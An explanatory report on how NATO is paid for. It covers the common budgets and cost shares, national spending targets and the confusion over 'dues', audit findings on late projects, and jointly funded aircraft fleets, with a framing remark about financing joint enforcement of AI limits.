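# NATO's common funding and national defence spending targets, and what they suggest for financing joint enforcement of AI limits

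## What does it mean to pay for NATO?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries: the United States, Canada, Turkey and 29 European states. The central promise of its founding treaty, which came into force in August 1949, is that members will treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. NATO is also an organisation, with a headquarters in Brussels, a chain of military commands and a governing body, the North Atlantic Council, on which every member has a seat.

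"Paying for NATO" can mean funding the organisation's staff, headquarters and some shared installations, or funding the members' own armed forces, which would do the fighting. Members pay for both, but the organisation costs a few billion euros a year, while the armed forces cost well over a trillion dollars. Much of the public argument about who pays comes from confusing the two.

States that enforce limits on advanced AI together would face the same choice as NATO members between paying into a shared budget and promising each other to spend money at home.

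### The promises in Articles 3 and 5

Two of the treaty's fourteen articles concern money and forces. Under Article 3, members undertake to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack", separately and jointly, through self-help and mutual aid. This is the closest the treaty comes to an obligation to pay, but it is loose. Article 3 sets no sum, share of national income or minimum army size, and the treaty has no penalty for a member that neglects its defences. Iceland is a member despite having no armed forces.

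Article 5, the collective defence clause, requires each member to assist any other that is attacked in Europe or North America by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The words "as it deems necessary" let each government choose what help to give. One ally could send an armoured division and another ammunition, and both could maintain that they had kept the treaty. Members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale writes in *Trump’s barrage of false claims in Davos about Greenland and NATO* that allies fought beside the United States in Afghanistan for years, and that Denmark alone lost more than 40 soldiers.

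Article 6 also limits the promise geographically, to the members' territory in Europe and North America, to Turkey, and to forces and islands in and around the North Atlantic and the Mediterranean. In March 2026 President Donald Trump asked European allies to help protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz during the American and Israeli war against Iran. They declined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NATO* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, and some reportedly restricted American use of their bases and airspace. The strait lies outside the treaty area, so Article 5 did not oblige them to send ships.

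### Forces under national control

NATO owns very little that can fight. NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the contributors to each mission on the alliance's eastern side, and almost all of them are countries. Eleven allies supply the fighter jets that police the airspace there, and twenty supply ships to the standing naval forces in the Baltic Sea. The report lists NATO itself as a contributor in only a few places, chiefly for its AWACS aircraft (planes that carry a large radar to watch for air threats), a surveillance force, and some tanker aircraft that it labels multinational.

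Ground troops follow the same pattern. NATO has eight multinational battlegroups along its eastern flank, from Estonia to Bulgaria, with about 10,000 soldiers in total. According to the Congressional Research Service, one "framework nation" leads each group and other allies contribute their own units.

Members also don't have to send anything to a NATO operation, even though the North Atlantic Council approves each one unanimously. *NATO's direct funding arrangements*, a 2024 background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that this is true even of an Article 5 operation. Governments volunteer troops, ships or field hospitals, and each pays for its own deployment. When the paper was written, the peacekeeping force in Kosovo had around 4,600 troops, and the 28 countries that sent them covered the cost.

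### Three channels for the money

*Common funding* is the money that all allies pay into three budgets. The Civil Budget covers the international staff at headquarters. The Military Budget covers the running costs of the command structure and the AWACS force. The NATO Security Investment Programme (NSIP) funds projects that go beyond what any single member needs for its own defence, such as military headquarters, fuel systems, harbour facilities and air defence communications. It helped pay for a $285 million depot at Powidz in Poland, where the alliance can store munitions and equipment close to its eastern border. Each ally's cost share, the fixed percentage of these budgets that it pays, depends mainly on its gross national income.

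Even here, member countries pay much of the expense themselves. The Military Budget covers the command structure's operations and upkeep, but the officers who serve in it are paid by their own countries.

*Joint funding* comes from a group of allies that choose to take part in a programme and agree its terms among themselves. They might develop a helicopter or a fighter aircraft together, or place a single large order for missiles, and they often set up an agency within NATO to manage the work. In January 2024 NATO's procurement agency announced that four members would buy 1,000 Patriot air defence missiles under a $5.5 billion contract. The order takes years to deliver, but it was worth more than all of that year's common funding. The total amount of joint funding is unknown because, as SIPRI points out, NATO publishes headline figures for the common budgets but nothing comparable for these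 programmes.

*National contributions* are everything else, meaning the forces, equipment and spending that a member controls and pays for itself. NATO also calls this indirect funding. It includes both a tank brigade that never leaves its home country and a frigate on patrol under NATO command. SIPRI prefers to discuss the cost of missions together with common and joint funding, because the allies agree on the missions in a NATO framework and place them under NATO command. That approach is reasonable for looking at political control, but NATO's own classification is more useful for the question of who pays, since the money for the frigate comes out of a national budget either way.

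### How small the shared part is

NATO members spend far more on their own militaries than on the alliance's common budgets. SIPRI put common funding for 2024 at just under €3.8 billion, or about 0.3 percent of members' military spending the year before. The share was again about 0.3 percent in 2025, when the allies' combined defence spending passed $1.4 trillion (in 2021 prices) by NATO's estimate. Common funding has since grown to around €5.3 billion for 2026, still less than half a percent of the allies' 2025 defence spending.

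A country's contribution to NATO's common funding is a small part of its national defence spending, and it counts towards that country's spending target. NATO (2026) defines defence expenditure as what a national government pays to meet the needs of its own armed forces, of other allies' forces, or of the alliance as a whole, and payments into common funding fall under the last of these.

A commonly funded fuel pipeline or command network that thirty armies depend on may matter more than its price suggests. But the common budgets are so small relative to total defence spending that the alliance's military strength must come mainly from what allies spend on their own forces. If every ally doubled its payment into the common budgets, total defence spending would barely change.

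How much a country appears to contribute to NATO depends heavily on the measure used. The United States' share of NATO's common funding in 2026 is 14.9 percent, the same as Germany's, but its defence budget made up about 60 percent of all allied defence spending in 2025. Both figures are correct, and both appear in *How much does the US contribute to NATO?*, an explainer by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The second is an imperfect measure of what the United States spends on the alliance because it covers the whole American military, including forces that have nothing to do with Europe.

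### Why a shortfall is not a debt

NATO's members have also agreed on targets for national spending. The target has been 2 percent of GDP since 2006, and in 2025 members pledged to reach 5 percent by 2035. A country that misses a target does not owe money to NATO, the United States or anyone else. If a country with a GDP of $500 billion spends 1.5 percent of it, or $7.5 billion, on defence, it falls $2.5 billion short of the 2 percent guideline. To close that gap, its government would spend another $2.5 billion on its own soldiers, ammunition and aircraft.

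Trump has long described low defence spending by NATO allies as a debt to the United States. At the Brussels summit in July 2018, he said that many members were "delinquent" and owed the United States "a tremendous amount of money", going back years. FactCheck.org wrote in *Trump’s False Claims at NATO* (2018) that countries spending less than 2 percent of GDP on defence have no duty to reimburse those that spend more. Christopher Preble, then at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the site that member states fund their own militaries and "don’t pay us to fund ours". The fact-checking site PolitiFact also rated Trump's statement false, for the same reason.

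In 2014, the allies spending less than 2 percent agreed only to "aim to move towards" that figure within a decade. The allies adopted firmer language in 2023. Erwan Lagadec of George Washington University told Dale, for a fact-check during the 2024 election campaign, that this was arguably the first hard commitment to the figure (Dale, in *Debunking five false Trump claims about NATO*). A harder commitment makes a shortfall more embarrassing and gives other governments better grounds to complain, but an ally that misses the target still does not owe anyone money.

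Each ally does have an agreed share of common funding to pay, and a government that withheld it would be in arrears in the ordinary sense. Dale found no sign that any member had failed to pay. An Associated Press fact-check from the same month, published by PBS as *Fact-checking Trump’s comments urging Russia to invade delinquent NATO members*, similarly concluded that members pay nothing to belong and owe only their contributions to a "largely administrative fund". That description slightly understates the fund's role, since the NSIP pays for depots and fuel systems, but the fact-check is right about what members legally owe.

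### Two meanings of "dues"

The word "dues" suggests a club with a membership fee, and politicians and journalists apply it to both kinds of payment. Trump has used "bills", "dues" and "NATO fees" for the 2 percent guideline. The usage has spread to headlines, such as the Washington Examiner's *Trump eyeing penalties on NATO allies not hitting defense dues* (Quarshie, 2026), on an article about national spending commitments.

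The same confusion makes the American contribution look larger than it is. In a 2026 television interview, Trump said that the country should not be paying "trillions of dollars to NATO". According to Dale in *Trump’s false claims about NATO, NASA, taxes and immigration*, he seemed to be treating the US military budget as a payment to the alliance. The United States is paying less than $1 billion into common funding for the year. When Full Fact asked the White House about Trump's earlier claim that the United States had been paying for "virtually 100%" of NATO, a spokeswoman appeared to confirm that he had meant overall defence spending.

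Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, used the word more exactly in June 2026. He told allied ministers in Brussels that America's "annual NATO dues" would in future depend on whether other countries met their spending targets, according to Tani (2026), in *Hegseth ties future US NATO commitment to allied performance*. By "dues" he meant the American payment into the joint budget that runs NATO's headquarters and other facilities, according to Cook (2026), in *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*. He was therefore threatening to withhold common funding because of what other governments spend on their own armies. A listener who assumes "dues" always means the same thing will miss that these are separate obligations, and that an ally could have paid its full share of common funding while falling far short of its spending target.

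### Public goods, free-riding and burden-sharing

The complaint behind the bad accounting is fair. If one ally neglects its forces, the alliance is weaker unless somebody else spends more to make up for it. Barack Obama made the point much more gently than Trump in 2014, when he said that collective defence means "everybody has got to chip in". Three terms from economics and alliance politics help to state the problem, and deterrence is the usual example for all of them. Deterring an attacker means convincing it that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking.

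A *public good* benefits every member of a group, including members that did not pay for it, and one member's use leaves no less for the others. If the alliance's combined strength deters Russia from attacking any ally, Portugal is safer whatever it spends, and its safety takes nothing away from Norway's.

*Free-riding* means contributing less to a shared benefit because others will provide it anyway. An ally free-rides on deterrence when it keeps a smaller army than it otherwise would because it knows that American, British or Polish forces already deter an attack.

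Politicians use "free-riding" as a reproach. Hegseth complained in Brussels that some of the richest allies "still seem to think the era of free-riding is here", as the German broadcaster DW reported. In economics, the term describes the incentive to spend less on defence when allies will provide it. A low budget does not prove that a government is acting on that incentive. The government may spend little because it is poor or sees no threat nearby, and it might spend just as little if it had no allies.

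*Burden-sharing* is how members divide the costs and risks of a joint undertaking. For deterrence, the costs include defence budgets and payments into common funding, while the risks fall on the soldiers a country sends abroad and on the territory from which other members operate. Governments disagree about how to weigh these costs and risks. After the 2018 summit, Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, said "It isn't just an accounting issue" and pointed to Italy's part in NATO missions. Italy then spent 1.15 percent of GDP on defence.

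## How does common funding work, and who pays what share?

The allies decide what each member owes for common funding in two separate negotiations. One sets the size of the three shared budgets for a given year, and planners and committees work on it almost continuously. The other sets the percentage each government pays. It takes place every few years, and governments have made much less of it public.

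### What the three budgets buy

In December 2025, NATO announced that the allies had set the 2026 Civil Budget at €528.2 million and the Military Budget at €2.42 billion. The NATO Security Investment Programme (NSIP) has a ceiling of €2.2 billion for the same year.

Besides the Brussels headquarters and its staff, the Civil Budget pays for small NATO offices in partner countries. The main unforeseen item in planning the 2025 budget was a bigger office in Ukraine, for which the allies allowed up to €15.1 million extra, according to NATO's *The 2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan* (2024). In most member countries, the foreign ministry pays the Civil Budget contribution. Defence ministries usually pay for the other two common budgets, as SIPRI notes.

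The Military Budget covers the running costs of the command structure, the AWACS aircraft, a second force of surveillance aircraft, and operations. The operations include a training mission in Iraq, the peacekeepers in the Balkans and a naval patrol called Sea Guardian. In 2024 ministers agreed that the command structure could grow to up to 10,060 posts by 2027, an expansion that will cost about €105 million a year.

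The NSIP is the investment budget. It had €5.65 billion of approved work planned for 2025 to 2030, most of it on communications and command systems, followed by bases and fuel facilities. Earlier, the programme put $190 million into the port at Rota in Spain, where American missile-defence ships berth. It also spent $384 million over thirteen years on security at the sites in six European countries where NATO stores nuclear weapons. Both figures come from *North Atlantic Treaty Organization Security Investment Program* (2022), the Department of Defense's annual request to Congress for the American payment.

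### From a military need to a finished project

A large NSIP project passes through six NATO bodies before construction starts. The Department of Defense describes the route.

1. Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that commands NATO's forces, identifies a shortfall and writes a statement of what it needs.
2. The Military Committee, on which senior officers represent each ally, validates the statement.
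3. Allied Command Transformation, a sister command that works on future forces, turns the statement into a *capability programme plan*. Its staff compare possible solutions, identify the risks and propose a way of buying.
4. The Military Committee checks the plan for military value. The Resource Policy and Planning Board, the senior committee for common funding, checks the technical solution, the cost and the choice of who will manage the work.
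5. The North Atlantic Council approves the plan and commits the money.
6. The Investment Committee authorises the individual projects within the plan and oversees them.

The Board also decides what is eligible for common funding, which covers only needs "over and above" what an ally requires for itself and what one country could reasonably provide to the alliance on its own. If Romania wanted to repair a runway for its own fighter squadrons, for example, it would normally have to pay for the work itself. But if NATO's plans required allied reinforcements to land at the same airfield, Romania might obtain common funding for extra hangars and fuel tanks there.

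This rule favours countries that station troops abroad, above all the United States. The allies will rarely pay for facilities that serve a host country's own permanent forces, but they will consider paying for forces deployed outside their home country. At Powidz in Poland, for example, the allies shared the cost of building a depot that holds more than $4.3 billion worth of equipment for an American armoured brigade of 4,000 soldiers. The Pentagon had reason to stress such benefits because it was asking Congress for money, but they do follow from the rule.

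In 2022 the Board also extended eligibility for common funding to more kinds of training and to some mobile communications links, according to NATO's annual report on common funding for that year.

An eligible project must also fit within the budget. Each year the commands, the headquarters staff and the managers of existing projects estimate what they will need over the next five years. The relevant committees examine the estimates, and the Board combines them in a Common Funding Resource Plan. The plan sets a ceiling for each budget for the coming year and gives planning figures for the four years after that. The Council approves the ceilings in summer and the Civil and Military Budgets in December. For 2026, it approved the ceilings on 16 July 2025 and the budgets on 16 December 2025.

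The ceilings do limit which requests NATO can fund. For 2025 the military commands asked for €2.459 billion, more than leaders had previously agreed to provide. The Military Committee considered all the requests valid but judged that NATO could accept the risk of leaving up to €38.2 million of them unfunded. The Military Budget for 2026 is still slightly smaller than the commands' request for 2025.

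All of these decisions require consensus, which means that the allies do not vote and any one of them can block a proposal. The Council often uses a "silence procedure", in which the secretary general circulates a text and it passes unless a government objects by a deadline. Secretary General Mark Rutte circulated an audit report this way on 10 June 2025 and gave governments two weeks to respond. The Pentagon assured Congress that no NSIP project could go ahead without American agreement, but every other ally has the same power, including Montenegro, which paid less than 0.03 percent of the budgets in 2024.

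Once the Investment Committee has authorised a project, a "host nation" manages the work. This is often the country where the building stands, but it can also be a NATO agency. The host nation hires contractors and pays them with common funds. After completion, it has six months to request a technical inspection and another six to request an audit. The International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN), an independent body that reports to the Council, then examines the spending. Finally, the Investment Committee closes the project and releases the host nation from its responsibility.

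### Growth since 2022

At the Madrid summit in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the allies agreed to raise common funding gradually. They committed €2.6 billion that year and €3.18 billion in 2023. The budgets came to just under €3.8 billion in 2024 and about €4.6 billion in 2025, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* The total for 2026 is around €5.3 billion, slightly more than the sum of the two budgets and the NSIP ceiling given above. This may be because the Council set the ceilings in July and agreed somewhat smaller budgets in December.

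On 22 July 2026 the Council approved the resource plan for 2027 to 2031, which raises common funding to as much as €6.5 billion in 2027, NATO announced. That would be 41 percent more than in 2025 and two and a half times the 2022 figure, without adjusting for inflation. The NSIP has grown fastest, from a ceiling of €790 million in 2022 to €2.2 billion in 2026. The new plan also covers NATO's programme of security assistance and training for Ukraine and a joint NATO-Ukraine training centre in Poland.

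On the same day, the Council approved a €27 billion programme for military fuel. It will modernise NATO's storage tanks and pipelines, many of which date from the Cold War, and build new ones in the eastern and south-eastern parts of the alliance. Aircraft and armoured vehicles use fuel quickly, and an army reinforcing Poland or Romania would need far more than the local supply.

This programme is unusually large. From its start in 1951 to 2015, the NSIP spent €33 billion in total, according to an audit report that NATO (2015) released, though inflation makes that sum look smaller than it was. At the 2026 ceiling, fuel alone would take the entire NSIP budget for twelve years. The allies will therefore have to spread the work over a long period or keep raising the ceiling, and probably both.

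### The cost shares

NATO publishes each ally's cost share to four decimal places, and an ally's share is the same for all three budgets. The table below compares four allies' shares in NATO's *Cost share arrangements* for 2023 with those in NATO's table after Sweden joined and those for 2026–27.

| Ally | 2023 (31 members) | 2024–25 (32 members) | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.1964% | 15.8813% | 14.9039% |
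| Germany | 16.1964% | 15.8813% | 14.9039% |
| United Kingdom | 11.1801% | 10.9626% | 10.3% |
| Turkey | 4.6838% | 4.5927% | 6.30% |

In 2024–25 the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and France together paid 53 percent of NATO's common funding. Italy paid 8.5 percent, Canada 6.7 and Poland 2.9, while fourteen allies each paid less than 1 percent.

When a new member joins, the other members' shares shrink. Sweden took on 1.9277 percent of common funding when it joined in March 2024, and the older members' shares fell by about a fiftieth. Finland, which had joined eleven months earlier, was an exception and kept the share it had agreed on entry.

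The shares also changed in 2026, though no country had joined. Turkey's share rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the American and German shares each fell by almost one point and the British share by about two thirds of a point. Turkey's increase offset about two thirds of those three reductions combined. NATO's tables list only the percentages, not the reasons for the changes. If the shares follow national income, the allies most likely recalculated them with newer figures, in which the Turkish economy had grown relative to the others.

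The United States and Germany pay the same although the American economy is several times larger. The United States had more than 45 percent of the allies' combined gross national income in 2022, according to the Department of Defense, which calls the American share "concessionary". The allies reached a political agreement in November 2019 that the United States would pay no more than the next largest contributor, Germany. A recalculation that lowers Germany's bill therefore lowers the American bill as well.

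### How the American share fell

The 2019 agreement continued a long decline in the US share. The best account of the earlier decades is *History of Common Budget Cost Shares* (1998), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US share of the infrastructure programme, which later became the NSIP, fell from more than 43 percent in 1960 to less than 27 percent by 1997.

That fall came partly from formal changes in the cost share and partly from special arrangements. Between 1971 and 1975, most of the European allies paid for a separate scheme to protect aircraft on NATO airfields, and the United States contributed nothing. Over the next four years, the allies spent a small portion of the infrastructure budget on American projects that would not normally have qualified, aiming to bring the effective American share down to 20 percent.

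In 1997 each budget had its own cost shares. The United States paid 23.35 percent of the Civil Budget, more than 41 percent of the AWACS programme, and 28.45 percent of the total. It produced about 49 percent of the allies' combined economic output, according to GAO figures adjusted for price differences, so it was paying less than its share of output long before the Trump administration.

In 2005 the overall American share of common funding was 25.8 percent, and a new agreement that year prevented it from rising (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The Congressional Research Service's *NATO Common Funds Burdensharing* (2010) put the American share of the three budgets at about 22 to 25 percent. The share was just over 22 percent when Trump began to complain about it. News reports from November 2019, including one carried by SpaceWar, described a further agreement to reduce it as an attempt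 to appease him before a summit. That agreement took effect in 2021 and cut the American share of new NSIP programmes from about 22.1 to 16.4 percent.

### What is public about the formula

NATO says a formula based on gross national income sets its cost shares, but it does not appear to have published the calculation. Outside descriptions disagree. The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that every ally except the United States paid in proportion to its gross national income. SIPRI refers to gross national income "and several other factors", which it does not list. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the shares were negotiated and depended on income *per person* and other factors. Income per person cannot be the main factor, because Luxembourg has one of the highest in the alliance and pays 0.16 percent.

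The older record shows how much bargaining the word "formula" can cover. GAO found that negotiators on infrastructure considered five things:

- each country's capacity to pay;
- how much it would use the facilities;
- the economic benefit of having them built on its territory;
- its other services to the common defence;
- various political and economic factors.

The criteria for setting each ally's share were broad enough to justify almost any result. Some allies tried to replace them with an objective measure such as gross national product, but the alliance never reached consensus on one. GAO could document the changes in infrastructure shares, but there was no record of the reasons for them.

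Two cases show how members have negotiated their shares. In 1965 the United Kingdom asked for a review of the Military Budget because its economy had grown more slowly than those of most allies. The talks reduced its share by 1.28 percentage points, from 19.5 percent. When Spain joined in 1982, the other members calculated from its GDP that it should pay about 5 percent. Spain objected that it would be paying more than Belgium or the Netherlands despite being poorer per person, and the two sides settled on 3.5 percent.

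In 1994, Canada decided on its own to halve its contribution to the NATO Security Investment Program. It found other allies to cover the difference, then presented NATO with the finished arrangement. NATO officials told GAO that without this arrangement, Canada would have had to keep paying in full or leave the alliance.

The calculation may well be more mechanical today. The published shares changed in strict proportion when Sweden joined, and the Pentagon recently gave a specific account of a rule based on income. But the American share, the largest exception to that rule, still depends on a negotiated limit.

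### The American bill in euros and dollars

In 2023, the United States paid 16.1964 percent of NATO's €3.18 billion in common funding, or about €515 million. In 2026, it pays 14.9039 percent of about €5.3 billion, or roughly €790 million. Its share fell, but its payment grew by about half because the budgets grew so quickly. In 2027, the same percentage of €6.5 billion would be about €969 million.

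If the United States still has 45 percent of the allies' combined income, it would owe about €2.4 billion for 2026 if it paid in proportion to income. The other 31 members therefore pay about €1.6 billion a year that the United States would otherwise pay.

The Turkish news report *NATO agrees to nearly $3B military budget for 2026* (Hürriyet Daily News) converted the Civil Budget of €528.2 million to $623 million, which implies about $1.18 to the euro. At that rate, the American payment is about $930 million for 2026 and would be about $1.14 billion for 2027, so it could pass a billion dollars without any change in the American share. A report that puts the 2026 payment at $790 million has probably printed the euro figure with a dollar sign.

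These sums are also approximate because an NSIP project keeps the cost shares that were in force when the Council approved its programme, even if construction takes ten years. The United States is therefore still paying 22 percent of some old projects. OpenOMB's *North Atlantic Treaty Organization Security Investment Program*, a federal budget document, records that Congress provided $481.8 million for the NSIP in fiscal year 2026, while 14.9 percent of the €2.2 billion ceiling would be only about $387 million. The older shares may help to explain the difference. The American fiscal year also starts three months before NATO's, which could account for some of it.

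If common funding pays for the whole fuel programme and the same rule applies, NATO members would pay their 2026 shares until the programme ends. The United States would pay about €4 billion.

An agreed share does not guarantee that a parliament will provide the money. GAO's *NATO Infrastructure Program* (1992) records that Congress cut the American contribution to the infrastructure programme for 1991 from $325 million to $192.7 million. The Cold War was ending, and NATO was already cancelling or postponing projects. In June 2026 Hegseth threatened to make the American payment depend on other countries' defence spending, which could also leave the United States paying less than its agreed share.

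### Late projects and unspent money

The most damaging criticism of common funding comes from NATO's own auditors. In a report that NATO released in 2015, the International Board of Auditors for NATO examined 156 of about 3,000 projects in the NATO Security Investment Programme and found that two thirds had missed their milestones in 2014. A closer review of 21 projects found costs about a third above the original plan, mainly because the projects had grown in scope.

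The allies also failed to spend all the money they had set aside. Between 2010 and 2014, annual NSIP spending was about 19 percent below the adjusted ceilings and forecasts. As a result, commanders did not have the communications systems and airfields that the allies had already agreed they needed.

A second audit looked at the earlier stages, in which commanders define their needs and committees approve them. The whole process could take 16 years, according to NATO's *Improving the Governance Aspects of the Common Funded Capability Delivery Process* (2016). A communications system requested in 2000 could have been obsolete well before it arrived. The auditors blamed a "tangled web of committees and boards". Several of these had to reach consensus separately on each step of a project, and they often worked at cross-purposes. Because so many bodies shared each decision, no single body was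 accountable for delays or rising costs. Earlier reviews had tended to add more bureaucracy.

The Resource Policy and Planning Board accepted most of this, but pointed out that delays are common in any investment programme worth billions and that NATO had concentrated for a decade on operations abroad. This is a fair defence of some individual projects, but it is less convincing for the approval process, which the allies had designed themselves and had already tried to reform several times.

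Consensus also means that no government has to pay for a project it opposed, which probably makes it easier to persuade 32 parliaments to provide the money. The audits did not set out to measure this advantage, but the allies evidently valued it. In 2016 they commissioned independent senior experts to review the system, and protecting consensus was a guiding principle of the review, according to a summary published by IT4Sec.

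The reform that followed in June 2018 therefore left the veto in place. It introduced the capability programme plans described above, so that planners would compare solutions and identify risks before the Council committed money. It also aimed to clarify who was responsible for each stage. An earlier initiative had set the goal of halving the time it took to deliver a project.

The allies have become much better at using the money, but late delivery has persisted. In 2022 they spent €779.6 million of a €790 million NSIP ceiling, and the share of the Military Budget that they used rose from 88 percent to 96 percent in a year. Of the more than 70 programmes under way at the end of 2022, 61 percent were close to their planned cost but only 19 percent were close to schedule, by NATO's count. Some of these programmes began before 2018, so the figures don't measure the new system alone. A comparison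 of the old programmes with the new ones would be more useful, but NATO has not published one. A year later NATO still called delivery "an area in need of improvement".

More recently, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that supports the alliance, described the system as "slow, fragmented, and risk-averse" despite the reforms, and argued that the need for consensus delays urgent work. This agrees with the auditors' 2016 findings, although it is a judgement and not a new measurement.

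Auditing and closing completed projects is slow as well. IBAN issued 57 opinions on NSIP projects in 2023, covering €315 million of spending, and 33 of them were "modified", meaning the auditors could not approve the accounts without reservation. Host nations had submitted these projects for audit an average of five years after asking for an inspection, and by then some had lost documents or the staff who knew the work. The modified opinions do not show that anyone wasted or stole the money. At the end of 2023, 358 completed projects worth €2.3 billion still awaited formal closure, according to NATO's *IBAN Report on the Results of the 2023 NSIP Audits* (2025).

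The public has limited information about how NATO spends its money. SIPRI criticised NATO in 2024 for publishing no full annual budget or financial report, unlike the European Union or the World Bank. NATO does publish short annual summaries and many audit reports, including the ones that document these failures.

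## How do groups of allies buy and run equipment together?

Joint funding lets a few governments that want the same aircraft buy it together without waiting for all 32 allies to agree. According to SIPRI, NATO still provides "political and financial oversight", and its auditors check the accounts of the agencies these groups set up.

Most groups work through the NATO Support and Procurement Agency (NSPA), which signs contracts and manages equipment on their behalf. Two allies are enough to start a "support partnership" there. The three best-known groups each run a fleet of aircraft, but they divide costs and control differently.

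| | Early warning aircraft | C-17 transports | Tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, July 2026 | 14 | 3 | 9, with 12 planned by 2029 |
| Full members | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Owner | NATO | The members jointly | NATO |
| Main base | Geilenkirchen, Germany | Pápa, Hungary | Eindhoven, Netherlands |
| What members pay for | Buying and upgrading the fleet | Flying hours | Flying hours |
| Who directs the flights | NATO's military command | Each member, within its own hours | European Air Transport Command |

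### The early warning aircraft

In December 1978 the allies agreed to buy 18 Boeing E-3A radar planes, known as AWACS. From more than 9,000 metres, they can detect aircraft flying just above the treetops, which ground radar has trouble detecting. One plane can monitor an area about the size of Poland, according to NATO's *AWACS* (2026). The fleet now has 14 planes.

The programme's 16 full members are the United States, Turkey, Germany, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Norway, Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Romania. They have spent or committed about $13 billion since it began, including $1 billion for a final upgrade that should keep the aircraft usable until 2035. Because the Military Budget covers the running costs, the fleet depends on both joint and common funding.

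The squadrons draw their crews from 19 countries, so at least three supply people without being full members. Allies can also contribute their own aircraft. The United Kingdom has only limited membership, but it will soon provide three Boeing E-7s with British crews to the same force. France has observer status and keeps its own early warning aircraft compatible with NATO's.

The force's commander reports to the alliance's top commander in Europe, but governments decide on new kinds of mission. In 2016 the United States asked for help in the campaign against Islamic State, and the allies agreed to send the aircraft within limits. The crews flew only in international airspace or over Turkey, and they did not direct air strikes. Members of a shared fleet all have to accept such limits, which a country with its own fleet could set alone.

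A joint purchase can also depend heavily on one large partner. In 2023 NATO chose the Boeing E-7 to succeed the E-3A. Seven countries were taking part in the project to buy six aircraft, according to Jennings in *NATO abandons E-7 acquisition as ‘strategic and financial basis has disappeared'*. The United States then dropped its own purchase, partly because of the cost. On 13 November 2025 the Netherlands announced that the partners were abandoning their purchase too, according to Shephard Media's *European firms express interest in filling NATO airborne early warning replacement needs*.

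In July 2026 a different group of 11 allies announced that it would buy up to ten Saab GlobalEye aircraft to replace part of the fleet. Seven of these allies belong to the present programme, and Canada, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden are new. The United States, Italy, Poland, Spain and five other current members are not taking part. Saab's chief executive said that deliveries could begin in 2030 if the two sides agreed soon, according to ch-aviation's *NATO pursues deal for up to ten GlobalEye AEW&C aircraft* (2026).

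### The C-17 transport aircraft

The Strategic Airlift Capability owns three Boeing C-17s, each able to carry 77 tonnes of cargo. Its twelve members are the United States, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Lithuania, Poland, Hungary, Slovenia, Romania and Bulgaria, according to NATO's *Strategic airlift* (2026). Other countries can join if the members agree.

The group considered having the whole alliance buy the aircraft, as it had the early warning aircraft, but chose a separate arrangement because Sweden and Finland wanted to take part and were not yet allies, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-17s in Hungary* (2011) explains. The NSPA manages the aircraft, which Hungary registered as its own. A multinational unit of about 145 people flies them from the Hungarian base at Pápa.

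Each member of the Strategic Airlift Capability buys a share of its 3,165 flying hours a year. The United States had 1,000 hours, Sweden 550, and Estonia and Lithuania 45 each, according to an article from about 2016 in the trade publication Defence and Security. The Netherlands has 500, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Airlift Capability C-17*. A new member would have had to buy between 45 and 400 hours.

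Members paid for the C-17s first, and they pay the operating costs at the end of each year, according to the US Air Force's *NATO forces a step closer to obtaining C-17s*. They also supply staff in proportion to their share of the flying hours. The United States provided one of the three aircraft, a third of the staff and a third of the money, and received just under a third of the flying hours.

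A government can use its flying hours for any purpose without asking the others. Hungary, which has no comparable aircraft of its own, could send aid to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. When requests clash, the group gives priority to NATO, EU and UN operations and to any member in a conflict or crisis. If the members cannot agree, the unit's commander decides, though by 2011 no commander had needed to.

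No member can veto another's mission, but each can keep its own people off the flight. The commander cannot order anyone to support a mission that their government has not approved. This mattered in Afghanistan, where the unit flew once or twice a week, because some members were not taking part in the war. The arrangement suits cargo flights because another crew member can usually step in. Major General Mark Schissler, the American who then chaired the steering board, thought a shared fighter fleet would be harder to run because members would have to agree on who could order an attack.

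Each country has equal input at the board's meetings on how the programme develops, however much it pays, according to Aviano Air Base's *Pápa hosts biannual SAC conference*. So Estonia, which pays for 45 flying hours, has as much say as the United States, which pays for 1,000. The United States may have had more influence in practice, because it trained the crews and its air force wrote the unit's first rulebook.

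### A tenth of the hours for a tenth of the cost

In the mid-2010s, the group kept its annual operating costs below its target of $133 million. If costs had reached that amount, an ally that bought a tenth of the C-17 hours, about 316 a year, would have paid $13.3 million, or about $42,000 an hour. Those hours would have covered 26 return trips of twelve hours each. The ally would also have provided 14 or 15 of the unit's staff.

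If the same ally bought only a twentieth of the hours, it would save $6.65 million a year, but its 158 hours would cover only 13 trips. The other members would lose nothing as long as someone bought the hours it gave up. If the ally later needed more hours, it could trade with a member that had some to spare.

The United States can subsidise the other members of the airlift group even though all of them buy hours under the same rule. The US Code's *Cooperative military airlift agreements* (2009) authorises the Pentagon to pay an "equitable share" of the group's costs, without defining the term. It also allows the Pentagon to do some of the group's auditing, inspection and contract work for free.

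### The tanker fleet

Tankers refuel other aircraft in flight, which lets fighters stay on patrol longer. The 2011 air campaign in Libya exposed Europe's shortage of tankers. Luxembourg and the Netherlands launched a joint fleet of Airbus A330 tankers in 2016, and Germany, Norway, Belgium and Czechia joined over the next three years. Denmark and Sweden had joined by June 2025, and Finland became the ninth member in July 2026.

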